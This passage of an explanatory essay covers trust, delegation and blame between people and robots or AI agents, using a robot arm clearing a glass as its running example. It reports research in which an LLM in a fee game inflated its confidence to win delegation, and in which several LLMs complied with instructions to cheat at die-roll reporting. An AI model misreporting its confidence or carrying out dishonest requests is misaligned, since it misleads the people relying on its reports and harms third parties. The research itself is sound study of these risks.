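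*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested deference in a simulated drone war. In the first of two experiments, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of the images had been marked. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When it disagreed, they changed their answer 58.3% of the time. Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed.

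These participants did not know that the robot was guessing, and nobody told them which answers were right. Changing an answer was reasonable if they thought the robot was more accurate than they were. But the robot disagreed with them on half of the trials, which was some evidence against its accuracy. If it had been right 90% of the time and its errors had been independent of theirs, it would have disagreed with them on only about a third. Holbrook and colleagues also found that people who considered the robot more intelligent changed their answers more often, so a belief in its ability explains at least part of the effect. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference.

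Belief in the robot's ability does not always explain why people defer to it. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what people remembered. Many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected that it was malfunctioning or that somebody had tampered with it, whether the robot was more or less transparent. The paper suggests that following the robot may take less effort. If so, a person who has seen the arm drop bottles and decided that it is clumsy might still let it take the glass.

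## Delegation: when to hand the choice over

So far, the person at the table has mostly stayed near the robot arm, ready to stop it. She could instead tell the arm to deal with the wine glass while she answers the phone. This is delegation, which means handing a task or choice to another agent while keeping an interest in the result, in this case that the glass doesn't break.

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone propose that an agent delegates when it needs or wants another agent's action and includes that action in its own plan. Their *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* distinguishes weak delegation from strict delegation. In weak delegation, there is no request or agreement. The person sees the arm heading for the bottles, believes that it can and will clear them in time, prefers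 to let it do so, and drops her own plan to clear them. In strict delegation, she asks, the arm accepts, both know this, and the arm is committed to her to do the job. This commitment raises the same problem for a machine as Gilbert's joint commitments do.

Weak delegation is close to reliance, but the task must be part of the person's plan. If she walks off because she doesn't care what happens to the bottles, she has left them to the arm without delegating anything. Nor is she delegating if the arm recommends leaving the glass until last and she agrees, because she has still made the choice herself.

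### From instructions to goals

She delegates more when she specifies less. In closed delegation, she specifies every action: close the gripper on the stem, lift it 20 cm, move it to the draining board, let go. In open delegation, she specifies only a result, such as getting the glass to the kitchen, and the arm chooses the grip and the route. She can also leave open whether and when to act. If she says "take the glass when it's empty", the arm only has to check whether the glass is empty, but if she says "take the glass if it needs taking", the arm also has to decide what counts as needing taking.

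People leave parts of a task open to save effort, but also because the agent can have information they lack. For example, a person can't tell a robot arm how hard to grip when only the arm has the sensor reading. For this reason, Falcone and Castelfranchi think that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves some of the task open.

An agent with this much freedom may do something other than what she asked. Suppose she tells the arm to put the glass in the dishwasher. Falcone and Castelfranchi's levels of help would then look like this:

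- Literal help: the arm puts the glass in the dishwasher.
- Overhelp: it also switches the dishwasher on.
- Critical help: it finds the dishwasher full and washes the glass by hand.
- Critical overhelp: it washes the glass by hand and puts it away in the cupboard.
- Hyper-critical help: it leaves the glass on the table, because a guest she had forgotten about is still drinking from it.

The higher levels require the arm to work out why she wants the clean glass. They also make it more likely that she gets something she didn't expect, even if the arm's only goal is to help.

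She also has to decide whether she, the arm, somebody else or nobody will check that the job is done, and whether the arm may refuse it. *Delegation as a communicative act* treats delegation as close to a request when the delegate can refuse, and close to an order when it can't. A partial refusal is also possible. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, consider agents that adjust their own autonomy when they are more or less confident than the person who delegated to them. An arm with a poor grip on the glass could report this and leave the decision to her.

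### What a confidence report is worth

Suppose the arm reports high confidence in its grip on 60% of attempts and succeeds in 90% of those. It reports low confidence on the other 40% and succeeds in 40% of those. With the usual scores, the expected score is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 for a high-confidence attempt and 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 9 = −4.2 for a low-confidence one.

| The person delegates | Average score per glass |
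|---|---|
| Always | −0.6 |
| Never | 0 |
| Only on a high report | 1.08 |

The arm succeeds 70% of the time overall, which is just below the threshold of 75%. Someone who knew only this average would never delegate the glass, so the report is worth 1.08 points per glass to her.

Suppose the designers reward the arm whenever she leaves the glass to it. The arm then gets the most reward by always reporting high confidence, so its reports carry no information. Instead of gaining the 1.08, she averages −0.6 if she keeps believing the reports and delegates every glass, or scores 0 if she stops believing them and takes every glass herself.

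If she would notice the arm misreporting every poor grip, it can still misreport some of them. Let x be the share of poor grips that it reports as good. If she delegates on every high report, she averages 1.08 − 1.68x, which is positive as long as x is below about 0.64. So the arm can misreport nearly two thirds of its poor grips before she would do better to ignore its reports.

### The Confidence Game

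Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study this problem in a model where the user can also learn from experience. For each task, she can spend effort e and succeed for certain, or pay an agent a smaller fee c to attempt it. Success is worth r to her. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth pr − c and doing the task herself is worth r − e, so she should delegate when p is above

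p* = 1 − (e − c)/r

At the table, the arm's success is worth 12 points more than its failure, and a success saves her 3 points of effort. The threshold is therefore 1 − 3/12 = 3/4, as before.

The agent knows whether each task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Honest agents report the truth, while strategic ones report whatever brings in the most fees. Agents also differ in ability, which in this model means how often a task is easy for them. The user doesn't know whether her agent is honest or how able it is. She can learn from its results, but she sees them only if she delegates.

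Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds and prove that strategic agents never report honestly in any equilibrium where the report matters. If they did, the user would blame any failure after a high report on bad luck, because even easy tasks sometimes go wrong. The agent would lose nothing by failing, so it would gain by giving high reports on hard tasks too.

In the last round, a strategic agent no longer has a reason to protect its reputation, so it always reports high confidence. The user should still delegate after a high report if enough agents are honest. In the wine glass example, at least 36% of arms would have to be honest.

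In the first round, the strategic agent weighs the current fee against the next one. Suppose a single failure would end the user's trust, and the agent has a 40% chance of success at a hard task. Bluffing earns the current fee but has a 60% chance of losing the next one, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 0.6 times the next one. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. It doesn't stop entirely, because the user would then start forgiving failures again. If the agent's reputation is good enough to survive a failure, it bluffs every time, however patient it is, so the user is least protected when she trusts the agent most.

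The agent might also hide its confidence in an easy task. This helps the agent only if the user takes low reported confidence as at least as good a sign as high confidence, which she would do only if she thought honest agents were in the minority.

Arghal and colleagues then used a large language model as the agent. They told it its true chance of success at each task, so it could not misreport by mistake. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that the agent always bluffs, the model bluffed on only 72% of the hard tasks. This was probably because it underestimated how often the user would accept a high report, not because it was reluctant to bluff. Its reports nearly always maximised its own estimate of its earnings, but it put the user's acceptance rate at 68%, when in fact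 she would always accept.

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice maths questions and judged how likely it was to be right. When the researchers asked for its confidence directly, it reported 82% on average and was right 73% of the time. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Among answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, accuracy was 87% outside the game and 74% in it.

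The researchers calculate that a user who believed the reports in the first test would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the model misreports, she would recover less than a third of this loss, because she still couldn't tell a particular bluff from an honest report. At the table, an arm that misreported 56% of its poor grips would leave her with about 0.14 of the 1.08 points. More able agents reduce the loss, but even if every agent is able, a trusting user who meets only strategic ones still loses 36% of the possible gain.

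These figures come from one model in a role that rewarded it for being chosen, and a formula stood in for the user. They don't show how often real assistants have such an incentive. Arghal and colleagues argue that nobody has to build in the incentive deliberately, because training on human feedback can also produce manipulative behaviour.

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for results. If the arm's designers scored it the same way as the person, it would lose an average of 4.2 points by claiming high confidence in a poor grip. But the user in the Confidence Game can't choose how the agent is rewarded, and neither can most people who buy a robot.

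She could also consult a record that the agent didn't write. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) sorts requests to language models into 30 types and uses people's votes between pairs of answers to estimate how often each model wins on each type. If a type produces many ties, the system treats it as risky and may ask a clarifying question or bring in a second model as a check. Gu found the task types help predict the votes, but did not test whether the cues help users.

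At the table, such a record would help only if it showed which kinds of glasses the arm handles well and which it handles badly, such as wet ones.

### When several people delegate

When several people delegate, their agents can serve them faithfully and still produce a bad result together. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses games in which each person, or principal, has one agent that acts for them. A delegation game consists of the agents' possible strategies and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

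In their example, two autonomous cars each choose between the autobahn, worth 6 points, and a beach road, worth 2. If both choose the same road, each loses 3 points to congestion on the autobahn or 2 on the beach road.

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beach |
|---|---|---|
| First car: autobahn | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they split up, they would average 4. Cooperation fails here even if each car wants exactly what its passenger wants. The cars could toss a coin for the autobahn, which would give each an expected 4, but the loser would then have to accept 2 when it could get 3 by joining the other car.

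A failure of control occurs when an agent doesn't act in line with its principal's preferences. Suppose the first passenger prefers the sea view, so the beach road is worth 6 to her and the autobahn 2, with the same reductions for congestion. If her car still joins the other car on the autobahn, she gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the other passenger gets 3. If her car followed her preferences, it would take the beach road and both passengers would get 6. Here, fixing the control problem also removes the conflict between the cars.

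Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into alignment and capabilities. A car may want the wrong thing or be bad at getting it, and two cars may want incompatible things or be bad at coordinating. The paper gives each of these four a measure from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment compares the agent's preferences with its principal's on a common scale. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
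- Individual capability is the share of the attainable range that an agent achieves, given what the others do. If the second car is on the autobahn, the first can get 2 or 3, so choosing the autobahn 80% of the time gets it 2.8 and a score of 0.8.
- Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to wanting the highest average for the group.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best possible result. Two cars that would each choose perfectly on their own score 0 if they always jam the autobahn and 1 if they always split up.

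Perfect control guarantees very little by itself. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games where every agent serves its principal perfectly, the only equilibrium is almost as bad as the worst conceivable result. If such agents also cooperate perfectly, no principal could do better without another doing worse, but the outcome needn't have the highest total value for the principals. Suppose one passenger is about to miss a flight, so the autobahn matters far more to her than to the other passenger. Her car may rank the roads just as she does, but if it still scores them 6 and 2, the cars' scores give no reason to let her have the autobahn.

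In simulations with randomly generated games, the principals' average result improved with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which the paper attributes to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. Alignment was also easier to estimate from data, because an observer can compare the payoffs of agents and principals directly. To judge an agent's capabilities, the observer also needs to know what the agent could have achieved instead.

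The model assumes that people delegate completely, but the person at the table can come back from the phone and move the glass out of the arm's path. Sourbut and colleagues leave games that allow this kind of intervention to future work.

### Does delegating change how people behave?

People may want an agent to act differently than they would themselves. Two sets of experiments on this seem to support opposite conclusions.

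In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), people played a game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units of money and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything.

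The fair solution is for each player to contribute 20 and keep 20. This is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who contributed less would make the group miss its target and have an expected payoff of at most 4. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 4 for everyone, because no player can reach the target alone.

In one version, participants chose one of five programs to play for them. Three programs always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4), one contributed when the others had given little, and one when the others had given a lot. In another version, participants set the program's rules themselves. They couldn't change anything once the game began.

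| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six programs that participants chose | 13 of 15 |
| Six programs that participants configured | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three programs | 11 of 16 |

Groups that delegated succeeded more often, but there were few groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large between the all-human groups and the two kinds of delegating group combined would still arise about one time in five. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), a preprint of the study, also reports that most participants were students and that the pandemic prevented further sessions.

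As further evidence, fewer participants chose the program that never contributed, and more chose the most generous one, than a model based on human play had predicted. Fernández Domingos and colleagues think that delegation works as a commitment device. A player who has handed over her decisions can't give in to temptation halfway through, or stop contributing because she feels betrayed. The paper cites an earlier study in which people also behaved more fairly when they simply had to state in advance what they would do in each situation, so committing in advance may matter more than delegating to a machine.

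Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found a much less encouraging effect. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others delegated the reporting to a program, in one of three ways:

| How participants reported | Honest participants |
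|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

These methods range from closed to open delegation, and participants were less honest at each step towards open. A participant who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, while one who turns the dial towards profit can leave the details to the program. When participants could choose whether to delegate, about half did, and they were about as dishonest as those who were required to delegate.

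The dial may make the effect look larger than it is. It had seven settings, and only the one for maximum accuracy counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues report that their main findings also hold when measured by the size of the reported rolls, so the way they counted honest participants can't explain the whole effect.

Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language, for either a human or a language model. In the die game, they didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when the instructions called for complete cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%, while about half of the human agents refused, although refusing cost them money.

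The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models. But a designer can't write a specific ban for every kind of cheating. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may comply less often with requests to cheat.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two designs differ in what people gain by behaving well. In the collective-risk game, a player who wants to keep her money needs the group to succeed, so committing to contribute can be in her own interest. In the die game, honesty only costs money. The discomfort of lying holds people back from cheating, and delegation seems to reduce that discomfort.

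The two studies also differ in how openly people delegated. In the collective-risk game, each program followed a definite rule, and players who picked the one that never contributed knew what it would do. The closest equivalent in the die game is having players write the rules themselves, which produced more honesty than the other ways of delegating. Giving players in the collective-risk game a dial between "group success" and "my profit" would be informative, but neither study tried this.

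A third difference is that players in the collective-risk game shared the consequences with five others, whereas Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no such social component. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also ran a tax game in which undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, and machines were still much more willing than humans to carry out requests for complete cheating.

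The results are compatible if delegation mainly removes people's reactions in the moment. It helps when it removes temptation and resentment, but does harm when it removes reluctance to lie. At the table, someone who would hesitate to put her flatmate's half-full glass in the sink might find it easier to tell the arm to "make some space".

### What people want to delegate

Most participants in both studies said that they would prefer to do the task themselves next time, including nearly three quarters of those who gave instructions in ordinary language. In the collective-risk game, players who had configured their own program were more willing than the others to use one again. Players also tended to underrate the programs. In the mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed very slightly more.

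For *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) collected about 1,000 responses from Americans on how much AI involvement they preferred in 100 tasks. The four options ranged from no AI involvement to full automation. The most popular option was for a person to lead and the AI to assist. On average, people did not prefer full automation for any of the tasks.

Trust in the AI's ability and values best predicted how much people wanted to delegate. They wanted to delegate less if a task required social skills or creativity. Neither the risk involved nor their own motivation to do the task had a clear effect. People also disagreed a great deal about individual tasks, especially cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Each version of the survey had only about five responses per task, so the results for single tasks are unreliable. The survey also predates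 the spread of capable language models, so people may now be willing to delegate more.

In the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, the participants who liked having a robot assign all the work are only a partial exception, because they still built the Lego model with their own hands.

Keeping some control doesn't ensure that people use it well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with a language-model agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how far people took part in each stage. Taking part helped people correct flawed plans and mistakes in carrying them out. But it didn't make them better at judging when to trust the result, perhaps because the agent's plans sounded plausible even when wrong. It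 also took considerable mental effort, left people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

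## Measuring each party's contribution to an outcome

Suppose the person leaves the wine glass to the robot arm and the glass breaks. We can determine how much the breakage causally depended on what she did, even if she did nothing wrong. Whether she deserves blame also depends on what she knew and what else she could have done. Chockler and Halpern (2004) point out in *Responsibility and Blame* that a child who pokes at a gun's trigger may cause a death without being to blame for it.

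### Counting the changes

The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when two acts happen together and either would have been enough, because neither made a difference. Chockler and Halpern therefore use a broader definition, on which an act can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in a slightly different situation. They then measure how different that situation has to be. The degree of responsibility of an act is

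1/(1 + k)

where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the act becomes decisive. An act that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote decides the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six scores 1.

Suppose the arm at the table loses its grip on the glass and the person, who could have caught it, does nothing. The glass would have survived if either the arm had held on or the person had caught it. Each party is decisive without any other change, so k is 0 and each scores 1.

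Now suppose the arm squeezes the glass too hard just as she knocks it with her elbow, and either alone would have broken it. Each becomes decisive only if we first remove the other, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the same number to check how well a system tolerates faults. If the arm has a good grip and she has a hand under the glass, either is enough to keep the glass safe, and each scores 1/2 for the glass's safety. If she is on the phone, the arm scores 1, from which the designer can see that there is no backup.

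### Dividing one breakage

The two scores of 1 in the first case add up to 2, so they can't be shares of one broken glass. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, does give shares. Each party's share is how much the result changes when that party joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

In the first case, the glass breaks only if both parties err, so whichever party comes second in the order gets the whole point. In the other case, either error alone breaks the glass, so whichever party comes first gets the point. Each party comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both cases.

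| | Degree of responsibility (arm, person) | Shapley value (arm, person) |
|---|---|---|
| The arm slips and she doesn't catch the glass | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| The arm squeezes and she knocks the glass | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The Shapley value is better for splitting the price of a new glass, because its shares always add up to 100%. But it gives the same shares in both of these cases, and a designer would want to distinguish them, because correcting the arm alone would have saved the glass only in the first.

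The degree of responsibility can also miss how many people contributed to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern compare a voter who wins an election 1–0 with one who is on the winning side of a 100–99 vote. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1, although the second voter could fairly object that 99 others voted the same way. The Shapley value is 1 for the first voter and 1/100 for the second.

It also doesn't depend on how much each party did. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses after one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it and another dumps 100. They give each person a score of 1/2 and suggest weighting the acts by size. But by their definition each person is decisive and scores 1, with or without weights. The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds, because either load is then enough to collapse it. Each person then scores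 1/2 without weights. With weights, the person who dumped 900 pounds scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.1.

### What the model leaves out

All these scores depend on which events the modeller includes. Suppose the arm's squeeze breaks the glass just before the person's elbow reaches it. A model that includes only the squeeze, the knock and the breakage still gives each party a score of 1/2. If the modeller adds which contact broke the glass, her elbow is no longer a cause and scores 0. The arm then scores 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the model includes the possibility that the elbow swings at the glass and misses.

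Failures to act are even harder to measure. The formula would give the person 1 for not catching the glass, but it would also give 1 to her flatmate, who could have caught it if he had been standing next to her. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes into account what is normal. If she usually watches the arm and he is usually in his room, a modeller can count her failure and ignore his. But what is normal at a table depends partly on what people expect of each other, so the measure of cause may already include some judgement about their duties.

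### How much of the decision is hers

A designer who is deciding how to involve a person needs to know what she will contribute on average, over glasses that nobody has lifted yet. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reject 1/(1 + k) for this purpose because it applies to one known set of acts and leaves out probabilities. They use entropy instead, which measures uncertainty in bits:

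H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If Z is the final action and Y is everything on the machine's side, including its advice, the human's responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y)/H(Z)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's part is known.

Suppose the arm advises "lift" and "leave" equally often and the person makes the final choice. If she always follows the advice, knowing it leaves no uncertainty about her choice, and she scores 0. If her choices are unrelated to the advice, she scores 1. If she departs from the advice 10% of the time at random, the two actions are still equally likely, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so she scores about 0.47. The score therefore differs from the percentage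 of decisions she changes, which is 10% here.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon system that classifies targets and a rational operator who combines its classification with her own observations. Her score falls as the system's sensitivity (its ability to tell targets from other objects) increases, and rises as her own sensitivity increases. She scores below 20% if the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, she scores 40–60% when both are accurate and 60–80% when both are inaccurate, because poor advice gives her little reason to change her mind.

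Her score also rises if she and the designers disagree about how serious different errors are. With a system three times as sensitive as she is, a large disagreement raises her score from under 10% to 40–50%. Likewise, someone lifting her grandmother's glass should give less weight to a robot arm's advice if the arm was tuned for cheap glasses.

A rule requiring a human to approve each action therefore does little to ensure that the human contributes to the outcome. Douer and Meyer's later paper describes an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a shot every time a light goes on. She formally controls the weapon, but her measured contribution to the outcome is 0.

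### When noise counts as responsibility

The measure fails to account for why the person departs from the advice. Suppose the arm's advice is right 90% of the time, whichever option it recommends. A person who overrules it in a random tenth of cases will be right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A person who overrules it exactly when it is wrong will be right every time, yet both people score 0.47.

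Someone who ignores the arm and tosses a coin scores 1, while someone who always does the opposite of what it advises scores 0, because the advice still determines her action. The score is undefined for someone who takes every glass herself, because the formula divides by H(Z), which is 0.

Douer and Meyer assume that the combined system has no internal noise, so they attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human. This works for their ideal operator, who departs from the advice only when she has seen something that justifies it, but real people press the wrong button or lose concentration. A designer could instead count only the part of the remaining uncertainty that the person's own observations explain. The random overruler would then score 0 and the perfect one would still score 0.47, but the designer would have to know what each of them had seen.

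### Measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the measure on people. (The paper's expanded formula has a slip. The numerator should be the joint entropy of advice and action minus the entropy of the advice, but it subtracts the entropy of the action.)

In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors. They judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classification system's result. For half of the students, the researchers made good and defective items hard to tell apart. Every student worked with two systems, one that classified 87% of items correctly and one that classified 69% correctly. Afterwards, they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

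| Person | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were fairly good except when less accurate people used the accurate system. These participants overestimated their own ability and would have done better by following the light every time. Some of their measured responsibility was therefore error, so the objection about noise matters in practice.

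In the second experiment, 30 less accurate participants used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One was tuned to miss almost no defects, so about half of the items it flagged were fine. As the model predicted, participants relied on this system much less than on the other. Their measured responsibility was 85% with this system and 43% with the other, and they rated their own contribution 4.2 and 2.3, respectively.

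Across the six combinations of person and system, average measured responsibility correlated at 0.98 with the predictions and 0.94 with the ratings. These correlations, each based on six averages, show only that the values rise and fall together. Measured responsibility could be 46% where the theory predicts 12%, and the correlation could still be 0.98. The ratings also depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much participants had contributed.

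Participants also rated whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". For the accurate system, less accurate participants gave an average rating of 4.3, though they had rated their own contribution at only 2.5. The questions differ too much to compare the ratings exactly, but people may well hold someone responsible for a decision even when that person contributed little to it.

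### Beliefs, alternatives and costs

As a first step from cause to blame, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over the situations it considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and nobody knows which. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and the others' is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the person at the table thought the arm had a 10% chance of slipping, her degree of blame for not stepping in is 0.1, even though her degree of responsibility is 1 if the arm does slip.

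The degree of blame changes if we use what the agent believes after the outcome. Suppose spraying a field raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before the neighbour is ill, there is a 10% chance that they will catch a cold caused by the spraying. Once they have a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 10/30, so the degree of blame rises to 1/3.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add what the agent could have done instead and what it would have cost. The blameworthiness of an act a for an outcome, compared with an alternative a′, is

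δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0))/N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was with a than with a′ (or 0 if the agent thought it was less likely), c is the cost of an act to the agent, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value for any alternative a′.

Suppose the person thinks the arm has a 50% chance of dropping the glass, and she could take it herself without any risk, for an effort of 1. If N is 10, her blameworthiness for letting the arm continue is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she would have to drop a pan of hot oil to reach the glass, which counts as 8 on the same scale, her blameworthiness falls to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the theory doesn't fix N. If N were 100, her blameworthiness in the hot oil case would be 0.46, so having to drop the pan would hardly excuse her.

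She can be assigned some blameworthiness even when she made the better choice. If she thinks the arm will succeed 90% of the time, letting it continue is the better choice on the usual scores, but her blameworthiness for the breakage is still 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The formula measures her connection to one bad outcome and does not include what she stood to gain.

It also leaves open whose beliefs to use. A drunk driver may believe he is driving safely, but we judge him by what he ought to have believed. If the person never read the manual's warning that the arm drops half of all thin-stemmed glasses, we might still put her δ at 0.5, whatever she believed.

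Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define intention: roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act not affected that outcome. By this definition, the arm that dropped bottles on purpose in Chen and colleagues' simulation intended to lower the person's trust, since it would have lifted them properly if her trust could not change. The blameworthiness formula can also be applied to the arm, because its software contains probabilities, alternatives and costs, but this doesn't show that a machine can deserve blame.

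Knowing that a harm is avoidable may not be enough for blame either. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) argues that an agent must also have known how to avoid it. Suppose one of two buttons stops the arm and the other makes it let go. The person knows that one of them would save the glass, but she isn't to blame if she doesn't know which one.

### Blaming a group

Measuring blameworthiness individually gives strange results when everyone expects everyone else to do harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen whose lake will die if at least ten overfish. Each is almost certain that ten others will, so each thinks his own catch makes no difference, and they all overfish. Every fisherman's δ is close to 0, but the group is clearly to blame.

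Friedenberg and Halpern therefore assess the group's blame first. They compare what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating, and reduce the blame according to how difficult coordinating would have been. If the fishermen shared no language, they deserve little blame. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members. Friedenberg and Halpern state that this is the only division with a certain set of desirable properties.

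For example, suppose the person and the arm could have saved the glass together easily enough that the pair's blameworthiness is 0.8. Alone, the person could have saved it only with great difficulty, which gives her a score of 0.1, and the arm could not have saved it at all, which gives it a score of 0. Her share is the average of what she adds if she joins first (0.1) and if she joins second (0.8), or 0.45. The arm's share is the average of 0 and 0.7, or 0.35.

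If the arm has no way to communicate, coordination is harder, and both the arm and the person receive less blame. This seems right for the person, but the designers who gave the arm no voice or warning light also escape blame unless the modeller includes them in the group.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees avoid the fishermen's problem in another way. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they hold someone responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

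- Agency: she is capable of acting intentionally and on her own judgement.
- Causal relevance: her act was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- Avoidance: she had a reasonable opportunity to avoid contributing.

The avoidance condition requires that a person could have avoided contributing to the outcome, not that she could have prevented it. Each fisherman could have avoided contributing by fishing less, even though the lake would have died anyway. Similarly, the person who knocked the glass can't excuse herself by pointing out that the arm was already crushing it.

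A responsibility void is an outcome for which no individual meets all the conditions for responsibility. In *Responsibility Voids* (2011), Braham and van Hees argue that committee decisions can produce such voids for causal, normative or epistemic reasons.

When one person acts with a robot, a responsibility void can arise if that person alone doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility. Suppose the gripper has closed on the glass and nobody can interrupt it, as in the games of Muvvala and colleagues. If it then crushes the glass, the person had no opportunity to avoid this at that stage. The robot's action was causally relevant, but the robot probably fails the agency condition. If so, nobody in this two-player game is responsible.

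Adding players doesn't always fill the responsibility void. Suppose an installer knows that the gripper slips on wet glass but not that anyone will use it on wet glasses, while the person using it knows that her glass is wet but not that this matters. Together they knew enough to prevent the breakage, but neither did alone. The void is filled if the installer should have warned her. Whether such voids leave a real gap in moral responsibility is a philosophical question that analyzing the game can't settle.

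### Decisions with many steps

Most of these definitions assume each party acts only once. Clearing a table takes many acts, and each can influence the next. Suppose the arm drops a bottle, the person loses confidence in it, and two steps later she snatches the glass and breaks it. To judge whether the drop contributed to the broken glass, we can imagine that the arm had not dropped the bottle. If we assume she would still have snatched the glass, the drop made no difference. If we let her react as she normally would, she would have left the glass to the arm, and it would have survived nine times out of ten. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a definition of cause that accounts for such dependence between agents' acts.

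It also warns that agents may be able to manipulate their own degree of responsibility. A related problem affects the Shapley value. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, show that it doesn't always give agents an incentive to perform better. A small example with invented team scores illustrates how this can happen:

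| | She isn't watching | She is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Arm acts without asking | 0 | 0 |
| Arm asks and waits | −1 | 2 |

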